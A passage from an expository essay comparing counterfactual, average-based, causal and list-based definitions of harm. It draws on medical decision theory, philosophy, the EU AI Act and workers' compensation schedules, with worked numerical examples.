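Beckers and colleagues reply that the theft seems harmful here only because it is wrong. That is plausible if Eve repays Bob so quickly that he never notices, but less so if he goes hungry for a month first. The definition can count the theft as a harm in that case if the outcome covers how Bob fares throughout the month, not just how much money he has at the end. But there is a more general problem: whatever the default is, nothing can harm a person who stays at or above it. A lottery winner who loses half the prize to a thief is still far richer than before winning, so the theft counts as a harm only if the default has already risen to include the prize. The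 definition gives the right result here if defaults rise with all good luck. But Eve's gift was also good luck for Bob, and nothing in the definition explains why the default should rise for the winner and not for him.

### Computing the verdict

Checking for harm is also computationally difficult. Deciding whether one event is an actual cause of another is DP-complete, and Beckers and colleagues note that deciding whether an event did harm is at least as hard. Problems in the class DP combine two tasks, finding something that meets one condition and showing that nothing meets another. Here, AC2 requires finding facts to hold fixed so that changing the cause changes the outcome, and AC3 requires showing that no smaller cause would do. DP-complete problems are the hardest in DP, and no known method solves all of them quickly. With 20 other variables in the model, there are about a million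 sets of facts one could hold fixed, and with 60 there are more than a billion billion.

In 2022, Beckers and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter in practice, because they expected models of harm to have few variables with few possible values, so a computer could check every possibility. Richens and colleagues answered that even their simple model of aripiprazole allows any dose and any degree of improvement, and that real clinical decisions involve many more outcomes, often over a series of treatments. The aripiprazole model is a weak example, because it has no variables between the dose and the improvement to hold fixed, and a programmer could round the doses to whole milligrams and compare a few dozen of them. A long series of treatments, each affecting the next, is a much better example.

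In the 2024 version of the paper, Beckers and colleagues make a more modest claim. They expect that the difficulty will not matter for many applications, and suggest that a policymaker with a large model could replace it with a simpler one. But the simplification needs care. A modeller who cared only about whether Batman died, and not how, would naturally drop the variable for being killed by the cannonball. In the smaller model, his heart attack by itself would no longer have harmed him.

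## Harm as lower average utility, without individual counterfactuals

Richens and colleagues and Beckers and colleagues both rely on a causal model that predicts how the same person would have fared under another act. For a patient, nobody can check that prediction. Some statisticians therefore want doctors to do without it. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, argue that a doctor needs only two figures: the chance of recovery with the treatment, p₁, and the chance without it, p₀, both estimated from patients with the same known characteristics. The doctor should treat if

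p₁ − p₀ > 0.

In the main example, 49% of patients recover with the treatment and 21% without it. The difference is 28 percentage points, so everyone should get the treatment, and no other rule that uses the same information would lead to more recoveries. If there are more than two possible outcomes, the doctor compares average utilities instead of recovery rates.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, give a matching definition of harm. Let U(1) be a patient's utility with the treatment and U(0) the same patient's utility without it. Giving the treatment does *interventionist harm* if

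average of U(1) < average of U(0)

among patients who share this patient's relevant features. These are, roughly, the features a doctor can use to tell which option is better on average. Counterfactual harm, by contrast, requires U(1) < U(0) for this particular patient.

Under this definition, whether a treatment counts as harmful can change as doctors learn more. The treatment discussed earlier raises survival from 50% to 80% but kills the one patient in five who is allergic to it. Giving it to a patient whose allergies are unknown does no interventionist harm, because it raises the chance of survival for such patients. Once a test can detect the allergy, giving the treatment to an allergic patient does cause interventionist harm, because it kills all allergic patients, half of whom would survive without it.

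Under this definition, harm also depends on the decision and not on its result. A patient who gets the treatment that is worse on average has suffered interventionist harm even if he survives. Zeus died after a transplant and would have lived without it, but he has not suffered interventionist harm if transplants help patients like him on average. This is an unconvincing answer to the question of whether the transplant harmed him.

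Sarvet and Stensrud argue that medical ethics often judges harm by average outcomes. A standard textbook lists a duty not to impose risks of harm, which a doctor breaches by departing from the standard of due care. Trials, which measure average outcomes, help to set that standard. If two treatments have the same average survival, a doctor may use either, even if one of them kills some patients whom the other would have saved.

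They extend the argument to American malpractice law, where courts ask whether the patient would have been fine "but for" the doctor's act. If liability requires certainty about this, it requires that such patients always die with the treatment and always live without it. We can state that condition without mentioning what would have happened to any individual. But a court that asked only whether the patient would *probably* have lived would need the probability of necessity, which averages generally don't determine.

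### The case for counting those the treatment kills

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, think that averages leave out something patients care about. Suppose a drug relieves pain, and in a trial 10% of patients die with it and 10% die without it. The drug may have no effect on who dies, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Mueller and Pearl expect everyone to want the drug if it only relieves pain, but they think the chance of being killed by it would deter people who don't urgently need the relief.

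It is not obvious that it should. A patient who can't tell which group she belongs to has a 10% chance of dying with or without the drug. If she cares only about survival and pain, she should take it. She has a reason to refuse only if she also cares whether the drug or the disease kills her.

Their main example uses the same survival rates as Dawid and Senn's, 49% with the drug and 21% without it, and the rates are the same for men and women. A survey then finds that 70% of each sex choose to take the drug when they are free to decide. Among men, 70% of those who take it survive, and so do 70% of those who avoid it. Combining the survey with the trial reveals what the drug does to men:

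1. Men who choose the drug and survive make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men. In the trial, only 49% survive with the drug, so these men account for all the survivors. Men who would avoid the drug therefore die if they take it.
2. Men who avoid the drug and survive make up 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men. In the trial, only 21% survive without the drug, so men who would choose it die if they don't get it.
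3. The drug therefore saves 49% of men and would kill 21%.

For women, the corresponding figures are 28% and 0%, because women who choose the drug have a much lower survival rate, 27%. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man has a serious decision to make.

They also claim that one can discover this difference only through counterfactual reasoning. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that the treatment a man would choose for himself is a relevant feature. Among men who would choose the drug, 70% survive with it and none without it. Among men who would avoid it, none survive with it and 70% without it. Giving the drug to the second group therefore does interventionist harm. If doctors let each man choose, 70% survive, more than if all men or none received the drug. Sarvet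 and Stensrud prove that, in general, trial and survey data together imply that a treatment does some counterfactual harm exactly when the data imply that it lowers average survival among those who would choose it or among those who would avoid it.

The proof concerns whether the data reveal any harm at all, not whether the two approaches lead to the same decision about a man whose own choice the doctor doesn't know. The calculation also assumes that the people in the trial and the survey are alike, which Dawid and Senn think is rarely true. They cite TARGET, a large arthritis study made up of two trials with nearly identical designs. Patients in the two trials differed from the start, and results differed between the trials even among patients who took the same drug.

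### When the two rules agree

Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, express Mueller and Pearl's proposal as a rule. Let P(benefit) be the probability that the treatment saves a patient who would otherwise have died, and P(harm) the probability that it kills one who would otherwise have lived. The doctor should treat if

P(benefit) > (1 + λ) × P(harm),

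where λ is the aversion to harm. By the theorem of Richens and colleagues, P(benefit) − P(harm) equals p₁ − p₀, so the rule is equivalent to

p₁ − p₀ > λ × P(harm).

If λ is 0, Mueller and Pearl's rule is the same as Dawid and Senn's, as Beckers and colleagues note in an extended version of *Quantifying Harm*. They add that the harm-penalized utility of Richens and colleagues generalises Mueller and Pearl's rule to other outcomes. The two rules can disagree only when the treatment saves lives on average but kills enough people who would have lived that Mueller and Pearl's rule withholds it.

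This is why Sarvet and Stensrud warn that, if policymakers follow counterfactual utilities, more people will in general die. Dawid and Senn illustrate this with λ = 2, which requires the probability of benefit to be more than three times that of harm. For the men in the example, 0.49 is less than 3 × 0.21 = 0.63. Unless the doctor knows what each man would choose, no man gets the drug, and 21% survive instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical, and they call the approach "dangerously misguided". Sarvet and Stensrud say that they don't promote either approach.

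People who give extra weight to harm think it is worse to kill a patient than to let one die, so for them counting recoveries isn't enough. But this view is less persuasive when nobody knows in advance whom the drug will kill. Each man in the example would more than double his chance of survival by taking the drug, and would presumably want it. If doctors could identify the men it would kill, Dawid and Senn's rule would also protect them, because their average survival would be lower with the drug.

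### What a trial can say about the number harmed

Mueller and Pearl could calculate exact figures for men only because they chose unusual data. A trial normally gives a range. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the narrowest possible range for the fraction of people whom a change makes worse off. For survival, we can derive it from a table. Let h be the fraction of patients who would survive without the treatment but die with it. A trial reveals p₀ and p₁, which determine the rest of the table once we know h:

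| | Die with treatment | Survive with treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive without treatment | h | p₀ − h | p₀ |
| Die without treatment | 1 − p₁ − h | p₁ − p₀ + h | 1 − p₀ |

None of the four fractions can be negative, so h must be at least 0 and at least p₀ − p₁, and at most p₀ and at most 1 − p₁. In other words,

max{0, p₀ − p₁} ≤ h ≤ min{p₀, 1 − p₁}.

Every value of h in this range gives a possible table with the same trial results, so a larger trial of the same kind couldn't narrow the range.

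If 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients survive, the share of patients harmed by the treatment is between max{0, −0.3} = 0 and min{0.5, 0.2} = 0.2. The treatment saves between 30% and 50%. Under the rule with λ, treating is certainly right if λ × 0.2 < 0.3, or λ < 1.5. If λ is larger, the trial doesn't determine whether to treat. Dawid and Senn's rule still gives an answer, because it uses only p₀ and p₁.

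Knowing more about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose half of them are young, and treatment raises survival from 90% to 100% among the young and from 10% to 60% among the old. The overall rates are still 50% and 80%. But the treatment can't harm any young patient, since they all survive it, and it can harm at most 10% of the old, since only 10% would have lived without it. The upper limit for all patients falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The range shrinks to a single value only if, in every group, at least one of the options has a guaranteed result, which Dawid and Senn call "a most unusual state of affairs".

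Watson and Beckers reply that a doctor may not need to know the harm exactly. In one of Dawid and Senn's examples, trial and survey data together put the harm between 0 and 0.12, and Dawid and Senn conclude that the counterfactual approach remains ambiguous. But the average gain is 0.28, so with λ = 2 the rule recommends treatment if the harm is below 0.28/2 = 0.14, and every value in the range is.

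With different survey data, Watson and Beckers find an upper limit of 0.16, which doesn't settle the decision. They lower the limit to 0.115 by assuming that the treatment doesn't reduce any patient's *chance* of survival, and the rule then recommends treatment again. Data can contradict this assumption but can't confirm it. If doctors gave the treatment with the deadly allergy to a random half of their patients, 65% of all the patients would survive. Because 65% is between 50% and 80%, the data would pass Watson and Beckers's test even though the treatment kills every allergic patient.

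### Russian roulette

The table assumes that there is a fact about how each patient would fare with and without treatment, even if nobody knows it. Dawid and Senn think this makes sense only if the universe is completely deterministic. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, describe a case in which the assumption leads to bad advice. In it, you have to spin the cylinder of a gun and fire it at yourself. The default gun has six chambers, but you may switch to one with seven. Each gun holds one bullet. You should switch, because that lowers your chance of dying from 1/6 to 1/7.

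Now suppose a life saved by switching counts as +0.5 and a life lost by switching counts as −1, which corresponds to λ = 1. Gelman and Mikhaeil treat the two spins as independent. The probability that you would die with the first gun and live with the second is 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42. The probability that you would live with the first and die with the second is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. The expected value of switching is then

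0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21,

so the rule tells you to keep the more dangerous gun.

The result depends on how we relate the two spins. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, also treats them as independent. But if everyone who would survive the first gun would also survive the second, switching would kill nobody and save 1/42 of people, so its value would be 0.5 × 1/42 = 1/84. We can't test which assumption is right by experiment, because only one of the two spins will happen.

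Gelman and Mikhaeil keep the extra weight on harm but apply it to each person's chance of survival. Switching raises that chance from 5/6 to 6/7 for everyone, so nobody loses by it, and the value of switching is again 1/84. They don't recommend this approach in every case. Suppose two snakebite antidotes each fail in people with a different genetic condition. The first condition affects 1/6 of the population and the second, independently, affects 1/7. The numbers are the same as for the guns, but switching antidotes now kills some people the old one would have saved, because they have a lasting condition that makes the new one fail. Gelman and Mikhaeil think a reluctance to switch may be reasonable here. Before using a counterfactual utility, someone has to decide which risks reflect differences between people and which are pure chance. They accept that this decision can depend on why we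 want to avoid harm.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, object that this remedy is ambiguous. Let y₀ and y₁ be 1 if you survive the first and second gun, and 0 if not. One can write the value of switching as "0.5 if y₁ is greater than y₀, and −1 if it is smaller", or as

0.5 × (1 − y₀) × y₁ − y₀ × (1 − y₁).

The two agree whenever y₀ and y₁ are 0 or 1. If we use the chances 5/6 and 6/7 instead, the first favours switching and the second gives −1/21 again. Gelman and Mikhaeil clearly average each person's outcomes before comparing them, but the original utilities alone don't require this.

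Koch and colleagues also think that the advice to keep the first gun sounds absurd only because of the setting. A judge might face the same numbers when choosing between releasing suspects and demanding cash bail, which prevents some new arrests and causes others. Bail would lead to slightly fewer arrests overall, but a judge who dislikes coercion might still prefer release. This is plausible, but the judge could also reach that decision by counting bail itself as bad, without using any counterfactuals.

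A trial can evaluate a counterfactual utility if and only if the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each option's outcome. A penalty for killing someone who would have lived doesn't have this form, because it depends on the combination of that person's outcomes under two options.

### Three tuberculosis treatments

Sawant and Stensrud illustrate their circle of switches with three imaginary treatments for latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. They rank six outcomes from worst to best and suppose that trials have found these probabilities:

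| Outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death within a year | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. TB resistant to strong antibiotics | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3. TB resistant to weak antibiotics | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| 4. Latent TB | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Cure with side effects | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6. Cure without side effects | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

A hospital switches to a new option if at least as many patients would do better on it as would do worse. The trials give only a range for these numbers, but the range is narrow enough to decide each comparison.

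1. *From no treatment to strong antibiotics.* A patient does worse only by getting outcome 2 instead of 4. Half of patients get outcome 2, but up to a sixth of all patients may get it who would otherwise have died, and they gain. Between 1/3 and 1/2 therefore do worse and the others do better, so the hospital switches.
2. *From strong to weak antibiotics.* A patient does worse only by getting outcome 3 instead of 5. Strong antibiotics cure half of patients, but up to a sixth of all patients may be people whom either drug would cure, and they gain by avoiding the side effects. Again, between 1/3 and 1/2 do worse, and the hospital switches.
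3. *From weak antibiotics to no treatment.* A patient does better by getting outcome 4 instead of 3. Each of these outcomes has a probability of 5/6 under its own option, so at least 2/3 of patients would get 3 with the weak drugs and 4 without them. Between 2/3 and 5/6 do better, and the hospital is back where it started.

Giving harm more weight can stop the hospital from switching. If harm counts more than twice as much as benefit, the hospital makes neither of the first two switches, because at most 2/3 of patients gain from each.

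Here too, a single fixed default would prevent the circle, though the choice of default can change the order of the options. Suppose a patient's outcomes under the three options are independent and the utilities are the ranks from 1 to 6. With no treatment as the default, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives an expected harm of 0 for no treatment, 0.69 for weak antibiotics and 0.83 for strong ones. With strong antibiotics as the default, it gives 0 for strong antibiotics and 0.83 for each of the other two options.

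Koch and colleagues prove more generally that any counterfactual utility ranks options consistently if the set of options and the assumptions about how their outcomes are related stay fixed. However, the ranking of two options may then depend on a third option, even if nobody chooses it.

Even with a changing default, the hospital can't return to where it started if it measures how much each patient gains or loses and switches treatments only when the expected benefit is more than 1 + λ times the expected harm. Benefit minus harm is the difference in average utility, so every switch raises average utility. Sawant and Stensrud's circle thus requires both a changing default and a rule that counts patients without considering how much they gain or lose. This combination is plausible, because medicine compares new treatments with the current standard of care, which changes when a new treatment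 succeeds, and several of the statistical methods for limiting harm use only the fraction of patients who do worse.

### The price of avoiding the circle

Sawant and Stensrud prefer interventionist harm, which can't produce a circle because each treatment has one average utility. But to calculate that average, we need to know how far apart the six outcomes are. They try three utility functions, all of which respect the same ranking:

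| Utilities of outcomes 1 to 6 | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 25/6 | 36/6 | 30/6 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 40/6 | 30/6 | 35/6 |

For example, the average for no treatment in the second row is 1/6 × 0 + 5/6 × 5 = 25/6. With the first set of utilities, no option does interventionist harm compared with any other. With the second, strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst, and with the third, the order is reversed. Sawant and Stensrud add that suitable utilities can produce any order of the three options.

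This dependence is easy to miss in life and death cases. If survival and death are the only outcomes that matter, the treatment with the higher survival rate has the higher average utility under every utility function that ranks survival above death, so ordinal utility is enough. It can also be enough with more outcomes, if one treatment gives at least as good a chance as the other of reaching each level on the scale. No two of the tuberculosis options meet this condition. For instance, strong antibiotics are better than no treatment at avoiding death but worse at avoiding drug resistance.

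The hospital's circular comparisons used only the order of the outcomes and some limits on how each patient's outcomes could be related. Interventionist harm doesn't need those limits, but in this example it can't be determined without cardinal utility. Two patients may rank the six outcomes identically, one with the second set of utilities and the other with the third. Strong antibiotics are the best choice for the first patient but do interventionist harm to the second, and a doctor who knows only the ranking can't tell the two patients apart.

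## Harm as injury, loss of goods or overriding the will

Several philosophers define harm by the state a person is in, or by what the person has lost, without comparing how well the person's life would otherwise have gone. They reason that a doctor who examines Phil's crushed windpipe can see that something bad has happened to him without a table of utilities or an opinion about what Knight would otherwise have done. Their definitions give easy answers in some cases that are difficult for the comparative account, and no one has to choose a default. Knight harmed Phil because he caused him a serious injury, while Batman didn't harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs because Robin has no injury.

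In *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, Shiffrin (2012) adds an argument based on the idea that preventing harm seems to matter more than providing benefits, often even when the benefits are greater. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if there is no other way to save his life, but a surgeon may not break a healthy stranger's arm without her consent to give her a benefit, even one that far outweighs the injury. Both injured people end up better off, so neither is harmed overall under a definition that compares overall welfare, and such a definition can't explain the difference. Giving harm extra weight, as Richens and colleagues do, wouldn't help, because their basic formula gives a harm of zero in both cases. Shiffrin explains that the rescuer inflicts a harm to prevent a greater one, while the surgeon inflicts a harm merely to provide a benefit. A defender of the comparative definition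 could call both broken arms pro tanto harms, but would still have to explain why escaping death justifies a broken arm and an equally large gain doesn't.

Johansson and Risberg group Harman, Shiffrin and Hanser as supporters of a causal account, on which harming someone means causing that person to be in a bad state. The three disagree about what makes a state bad, so the account may still depend on welfare.

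### A list of bad states

*Harming as Causing Harm* (Harman 2009) begins with a woman who has a temporary medical condition. If she conceives now, her child will be blind, but if she waits three months, she will have a different child, who will be able to see. Most people think she should wait, and the natural explanation is that conceiving now would harm the child. But the blind child has a life worth living and would otherwise never have existed, so he is no worse off than he would have been.

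Harman avoids the problem by listing states that are bad in themselves, whatever the alternative was. An act harms someone if it causes "pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability, or death". To explain what unites these states, she suggests that they are all worse in some way than the normal healthy state for a member of the person's species.

On this view a life-saving operation harms the patient, since it causes pain and injury, and Harman accepts this. The surgeon acts permissibly because the operation prevents a greater harm, and Harman thinks counting the operation as a harm explains why surgery should be a last resort. However, someone still has to judge that death is the greater harm, and the list of harms is unranked. The judgement is easy here, but it would be much harder if the operation prevented years of moderate pain by causing a permanent disability.

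A patient who improves without fully recovering is another problem for the list. Suppose a film of fatty tissue covers a man's retina and leaves him legally blind. A surgeon removes as much of it as is safe, and the man can then make out shapes and colours but not fine detail. The surgeon has caused him to have dim vision, which is a bad state, but surely hasn't harmed him. Harman replies that the surgeon caused this particular impairment but didn't cause the man to be visually impaired, since he already was. But that answer would also clear a drunk in a bar who hits a man with a broken bottle and worsens his already poor sight, since the drunk hasn't caused him to be visually impaired either. Harman therefore suggests that an act also harms someone if it causes them to be in a bad state *rather than in a better one*. Like conditions H1 and H2 in the definition by Beckers and colleagues,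 this condition needs a ranking of states.

The extra condition adds to the list but doesn't correct it. In *Harm*, Rabenberg (2015) imagines that you have just lost your right arm and a wizard gives you a new one, which hurts whenever you raise it above your head. The pain is new and the wizard caused it, so by Harman's list the wizard harmed you. Rabenberg finds this implausible, since a mediocre arm is better than none. Harman could treat the case like the operation, as a harm that a greater good justifies, but most people would probably say that the wizard only helped you.

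The list also misses some losses. A lottery winner who loses half the prize to a thief isn't in any of the listed states. Harman offers only sufficient conditions, so she can say that the theft was a harm of some other kind, but a machine that used only the list would not count it as a harm.

Applying Harman's list doesn't require measuring how well a life is going, but choosing what goes on it requires judgments about welfare. She includes states because she thinks they are bad for people, and not everyone agrees about all of them. Shiffrin points out that many people on nineteenth-century Martha's Vineyard, both hearing and deaf, used sign language, and that being deaf there might have been a much smaller harm than elsewhere, or none. The list also doesn't specify how bad each state is. Harman thinks that nothing could justify creating a child who would suffer a year of agony. She also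 observes that people disagree about whether a woman who could only have deaf children may have one, and suggests that they disagree about how bad deafness is.

### Conditions that oppose the will

Shiffrin mainly objects that Harman's list doesn't explain what damage to health has in common with other harms. Many harms leave a person's health intact, and she doubts that ill health is what makes rape harmful. *Harming and Procreating* (Hanser 2009) quotes her 1999 article, which proposed that harms are conditions that produce "a significant chasm or conflict between one's will and one's experience", or between one's will and one's life or circumstances. On this account, pain is an intrusion that people have to endure, and death is an extreme case because it removes any possibility of exercising the will.

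For Shiffrin, a condition can be a harm even if nobody caused it. She says a storm or an avalanche can bring a person the same harm as an attacker who inflicts similar injuries, and that others have similar reasons to help. But she doesn't count every loss as a harm. She thinks a billionaire who accidentally loses a thousand dollars hasn't been harmed. One of her reasons is that if every loss were a harm, taking undeserved wealth from the rich to achieve equality would always harm them.

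Rabenberg finds this verdict strange. He argues that the billionaire would surely have suffered a harm if a thief had taken the thousand dollars. The theft would also have wronged her, but he considers the wrong separate from the harm, so he concludes that the accidental loss must be a harm too. Shiffrin's notes suggest two replies. Some conditions may be harms only because of how they came about, for example through a violation of rights. A severe loss can also be a harm if it leaves people in circumstances that are foreign to them, given their expectations and what they have invested in their present lives. On the second reply, the theft of half a lottery prize might not harm a winner who has barely absorbed the news, but might well harm one who has already given up a job and bought a house.

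Rabenberg has other counterexamples to the idea that people suffer harm exactly when they are in a condition that conflicts with their will.

- *Mice.* He doubts that they have wills but is sure that they can suffer harm. Shiffrin says that we speak of harm to plants and insects in an extended sense, and that she is after the core notion that matters in moral theory. Rabenberg answers that killing and maiming are standard examples of harm and that many people think harm to animals matters morally.
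- *An unconscious victim.* If someone breaks your arm while you are unconscious and mends it before you wake, your will never meets any resistance. Shiffrin could say that you would have objected if you had been able to.
- *Masochists and the severely depressed.* A masochist's injuries are in accordance with his will. Bob, who is so depressed that he wants nothing at all, has no will for a broken arm to oppose. Asking what they would object to doesn't help in either case.
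- *A child in the mud.* A parent who orders a child to stop playing in the mud certainly opposes the child's will, but does no harm.

Shiffrin can deal with the child's case most easily. She says that many preferences can go unmet without making a person's life foreign to them, so an afternoon without mud is too small a matter to count as harm. Bob's case is harder. Shiffrin could point out that his arm hurts, and that pain intrudes on a person's experience whatever else they want. But if pain is a harm even for someone with no will, conflict with the will can't be what makes it one.

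De Villiers-Botha keeps the general idea but loosens the requirement. In *Harm as negative prudential value*, she says that to suffer harm is to undergo something one disvalues from one's own point of view. This definition counts the mice as harmed, since they try not to be eaten and don't need to reason about it. A surgeon harms a patient who has refused an operation, but not one who has consented to it for its benefits. A vegan who unknowingly eats a meal containing animal products is harmed even if she enjoys it. De Villiers-Botha denies that people can rationally will to suffer harm, so she would presumably say that the masochist's injuries don't harm him.

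Both philosophers replace welfare with the person's own attitudes. This is practical because people can say yes or no, so a machine forbidden to do anything to a person without consent would not need to rank that person's possible lives. But when nobody can ask, the machine would have to predict what the person would object to, which requires the kind of model of human preferences that Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to leave out. It is also unclear which attitudes should count. Taking the gun away from the boy who wants to pull the trigger opposes his will at that moment. To avoid calling this a harm, one would have to set that wish aside, as desire theorists do when they define welfare.

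### Losing basic goods

Hanser thinks that the typical harm is an event, the loss of a "basic good" such as sight. Someone who goes blind suffers harm, but someone born blind doesn't, because they never had sight to lose. In his main case, a government chooses a cheap energy policy and buries radioactive waste in a region that will later have earthquakes. Three centuries later, the waste leaks and injures thousands of people. The policy has changed so many lives by then that these people would not have existed without it. Hanser says that they still suffered harm, and that the policymakers harmed them, because they had their health and lost it. On his view, Harman's blind child suffers no harm in being blind, though the blindness is still bad for him. Hanser describes the disagreement with Harman and Shiffrin as more verbal than real.

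In a 2008 article that Rabenberg discusses in detail, Hanser also counts being kept from a basic good as a harm, so stealing a patient's medicine harms the patient. The article's best argument against lists of bad states is the case of a genius whose brain injury leaves her with average intelligence. She has lost a great deal even though she isn't badly off.

To decide whether a medical treatment harms someone, Hanser compares levels of functioning. Suppose an eye operation improves a patient's vision from 20/250 to 20/200. The patient still sees poorly, but better than before, so the operation did no harm. Now suppose a drug cures a patient's paralysis but damages perfect eyesight. The drug harms the patient's sight, though the cure justifies that harm. Hanser says this method compares degrees of harm "along a single dimension of functioning", not levels of well-being, and concedes that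 an account of harming can't avoid comparisons altogether.

An advantage of Hanser's account is that it can measure harm within one dimension without a welfare function. An optician, for example, can measure eyesight without knowing how well the patient's life is going. But to judge that the drug was justified, we also need to know how much eyesight is worth giving up to be able to walk, and an eye test doesn't measure that.

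Deciding which goods are basic also requires some idea of welfare. Hanser roughly describes them, in a passage Rabenberg quotes, as goods that make possible many of the potential components of "a reasonably happy life". Money fits this description quite well, although Hanser's usual examples are powers of body and mind. If money is a basic good, the theft of half a lottery prize is a harm, and so is the billionaire's accidental loss. If it isn't, the theft is a harm only if it deprives the winner of some other basic good. Deciding whether money is a basic good therefore requires knowing what a happy life consists of.

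Rabenberg's main objection is that keeping someone from a good isn't always harmful. He compares two cases. In one, Bob's cold is about to clear up, but someone warms the room and keeps the germs alive for another day. In the other, Bob is healthy and has taken a pill that would give him a bodybuilder's physique, but warming the room stops it from working. Bob loses more in the second case, but Rabenberg thinks he suffers harm only in the first, because only the first leaves him in poor condition. He proposes that people suffer harm if and only if they decline in some component of well-being, or miss an improvement in some respect and so remain badly off in that respect. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, proposes a simpler combination, in which people suffer harm if and only if they are worse off or badly off. Both proposals cover more cases than a list does, but both still rely on welfare.

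### The trouble with death

Death is on Harman's list, but it may not belong there. If people cease to exist when they die, they aren't in a bad state afterwards. Hanser describes death as the loss of a person's "vital powers", and Rabenberg replies that a person who loses those powers no longer exists to lack them. Hanser later granted that death is a special case. Shiffrin suggests that a person's life may in some sense extend beyond the death of the body, so that death can still harm that person.

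Pitcovski (2022), in *Explaining Harm*, accounts for the harm of death by counting both the bad states that exist because of an event and the good ones that fail to exist because of it. On this definition, a painless killing can be a grave harm. But to apply it, we have to make a judgement about welfare, namely how good the victim's remaining years would have been.

A list of harms can avoid these puzzles by simply including "death". Every death then counts the same, whether it is that of a healthy woman of twenty or a man of ninety-five who is in agony and wants to die. A designer might accept this, because a machine that never killed anyone would make far fewer terrible mistakes than one that tried to work out whose death was a harm. But that machine couldn't help a doctor decide when to stop treating the man.

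### Departures from normal function

Harman's remark about the normal healthy state of a species suggests that biology might supply the list, leaving the author nothing to choose. The best-known attempt to define health in this way is the philosopher Christopher Boorse's *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), which uses a three-step method.

1. Choose a reference class, which is an age group of one sex of a species, such as women in their thirties.
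2. Find out what each organ or process typically contributes to survival and reproduction in that class. This is its normal function.
3. Compare the individual with the class. If a part of the body works less efficiently than is typical, the condition is a disease in Boorse's broad sense, which includes injuries.

If harm is defined as injury that puts a function below its normal range, we can identify it without judging whether the condition is bad for the person. A machine could in principle store the normal range for each function and avoid any act that would push someone below it.

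Boorse wanted to define disease, however, and the psychologist and philosopher Jerome Wakefield argues that a failure of function isn't enough even for that. In *The Concept of Mental Disorder* (1992), Wakefield defines a disorder as a *harmful dysfunction*. A dysfunction is the failure of an internal mechanism to do what evolution selected it to do, and whether it is harmful depends on the standards of the person's culture. Wakefield mentions fused toes and a heart on the wrong side of the body. Both result from a failure in the body's development, but the person may get along well. A person with one failed kidney may never notice, and surgeons who remove a kidney from a living donor don't think they are giving the donor a disorder.

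Boorse's measure would be even less suitable as a definition of harm. A woman who chooses to be sterilised loses a function typical of her age and sex, but she gets what she wanted. Grief, unjust imprisonment and the theft of half a lottery prize need not impair any organ. Boorse's measure leaves out welfare, but it measures only biological function, and Wakefield has to add a value judgement to get from there to harm. *Harm and the boundaries of disease* adds that writers who link disease to harm tend to rely on obvious examples such as death and dismemberment, and say too little about harm itself to settle milder cases.

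### Lists in law

Legislators often use lists because officials have to reach the same verdict in similar cases. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a "serious incident" in Article 3(49) as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
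- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A company can apply much of this without asking about anyone's welfare. If a system leads to a patient's death, the company doesn't have to consider how many good years the patient had left. If a recruitment system unlawfully rejects a woman because of her sex, that can be a serious incident even if she finds a better job the next day.

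But two of the four entries contain the word "harm", and three contain "serious", which the Act doesn't define. Somebody must therefore decide whether a broken wrist or a month of insomnia is serious. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices leaves less to decide, because it lists signs of a serious deterioration in health for clinical studies of a device, including life-threatening illness, permanent impairment and a stay in hospital.

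The AI Act doesn't rank the four results by how bad they are, but it sets different deadlines for reporting them. The deadline is generally 15 days, with 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The shorter deadline for infrastructure presumably reflects urgency, since few people would say that a power cut is worse than a death. A machine that had to choose between a death and a power cut would need a ranking other than the order of these deadlines.

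Compensation law does assign numbers to injuries. The US Longshore and Harbor Workers' Compensation Act, which covers dock workers among others, lists permanent injuries. For each one, the worker receives two-thirds of their average weekly wage for a fixed number of weeks.

| Loss | Weeks of pay |
|---|---|
| Arm | 312 |
| Leg | 288 |
| Eye | 160 |
| Thumb | 75 |
| First finger | 46 |
| Little finger | 15 |

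Two dockers on the same wage who each lose a thumb receive the same compensation, even if one of them plays the violin every evening. Officials don't have to ask what the thumb meant to either man, because Congress has set its value at five little fingers, or a little less than half an eye. A bare list of harms is a utility function with only two levels, whereas this schedule is cardinal, though its numbers determine compensation and are not presented as a measure of welfare.

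Officials still have to use their judgement where the schedule doesn't set an exact amount. If a worker loses only part of the use of a leg, they must estimate the percentage lost. For serious disfigurement of the face, they award whatever is "proper and equitable", up to $7,500. For injuries that aren't on the schedule, such as damage to the back, they work out how much earning capacity the worker has lost.

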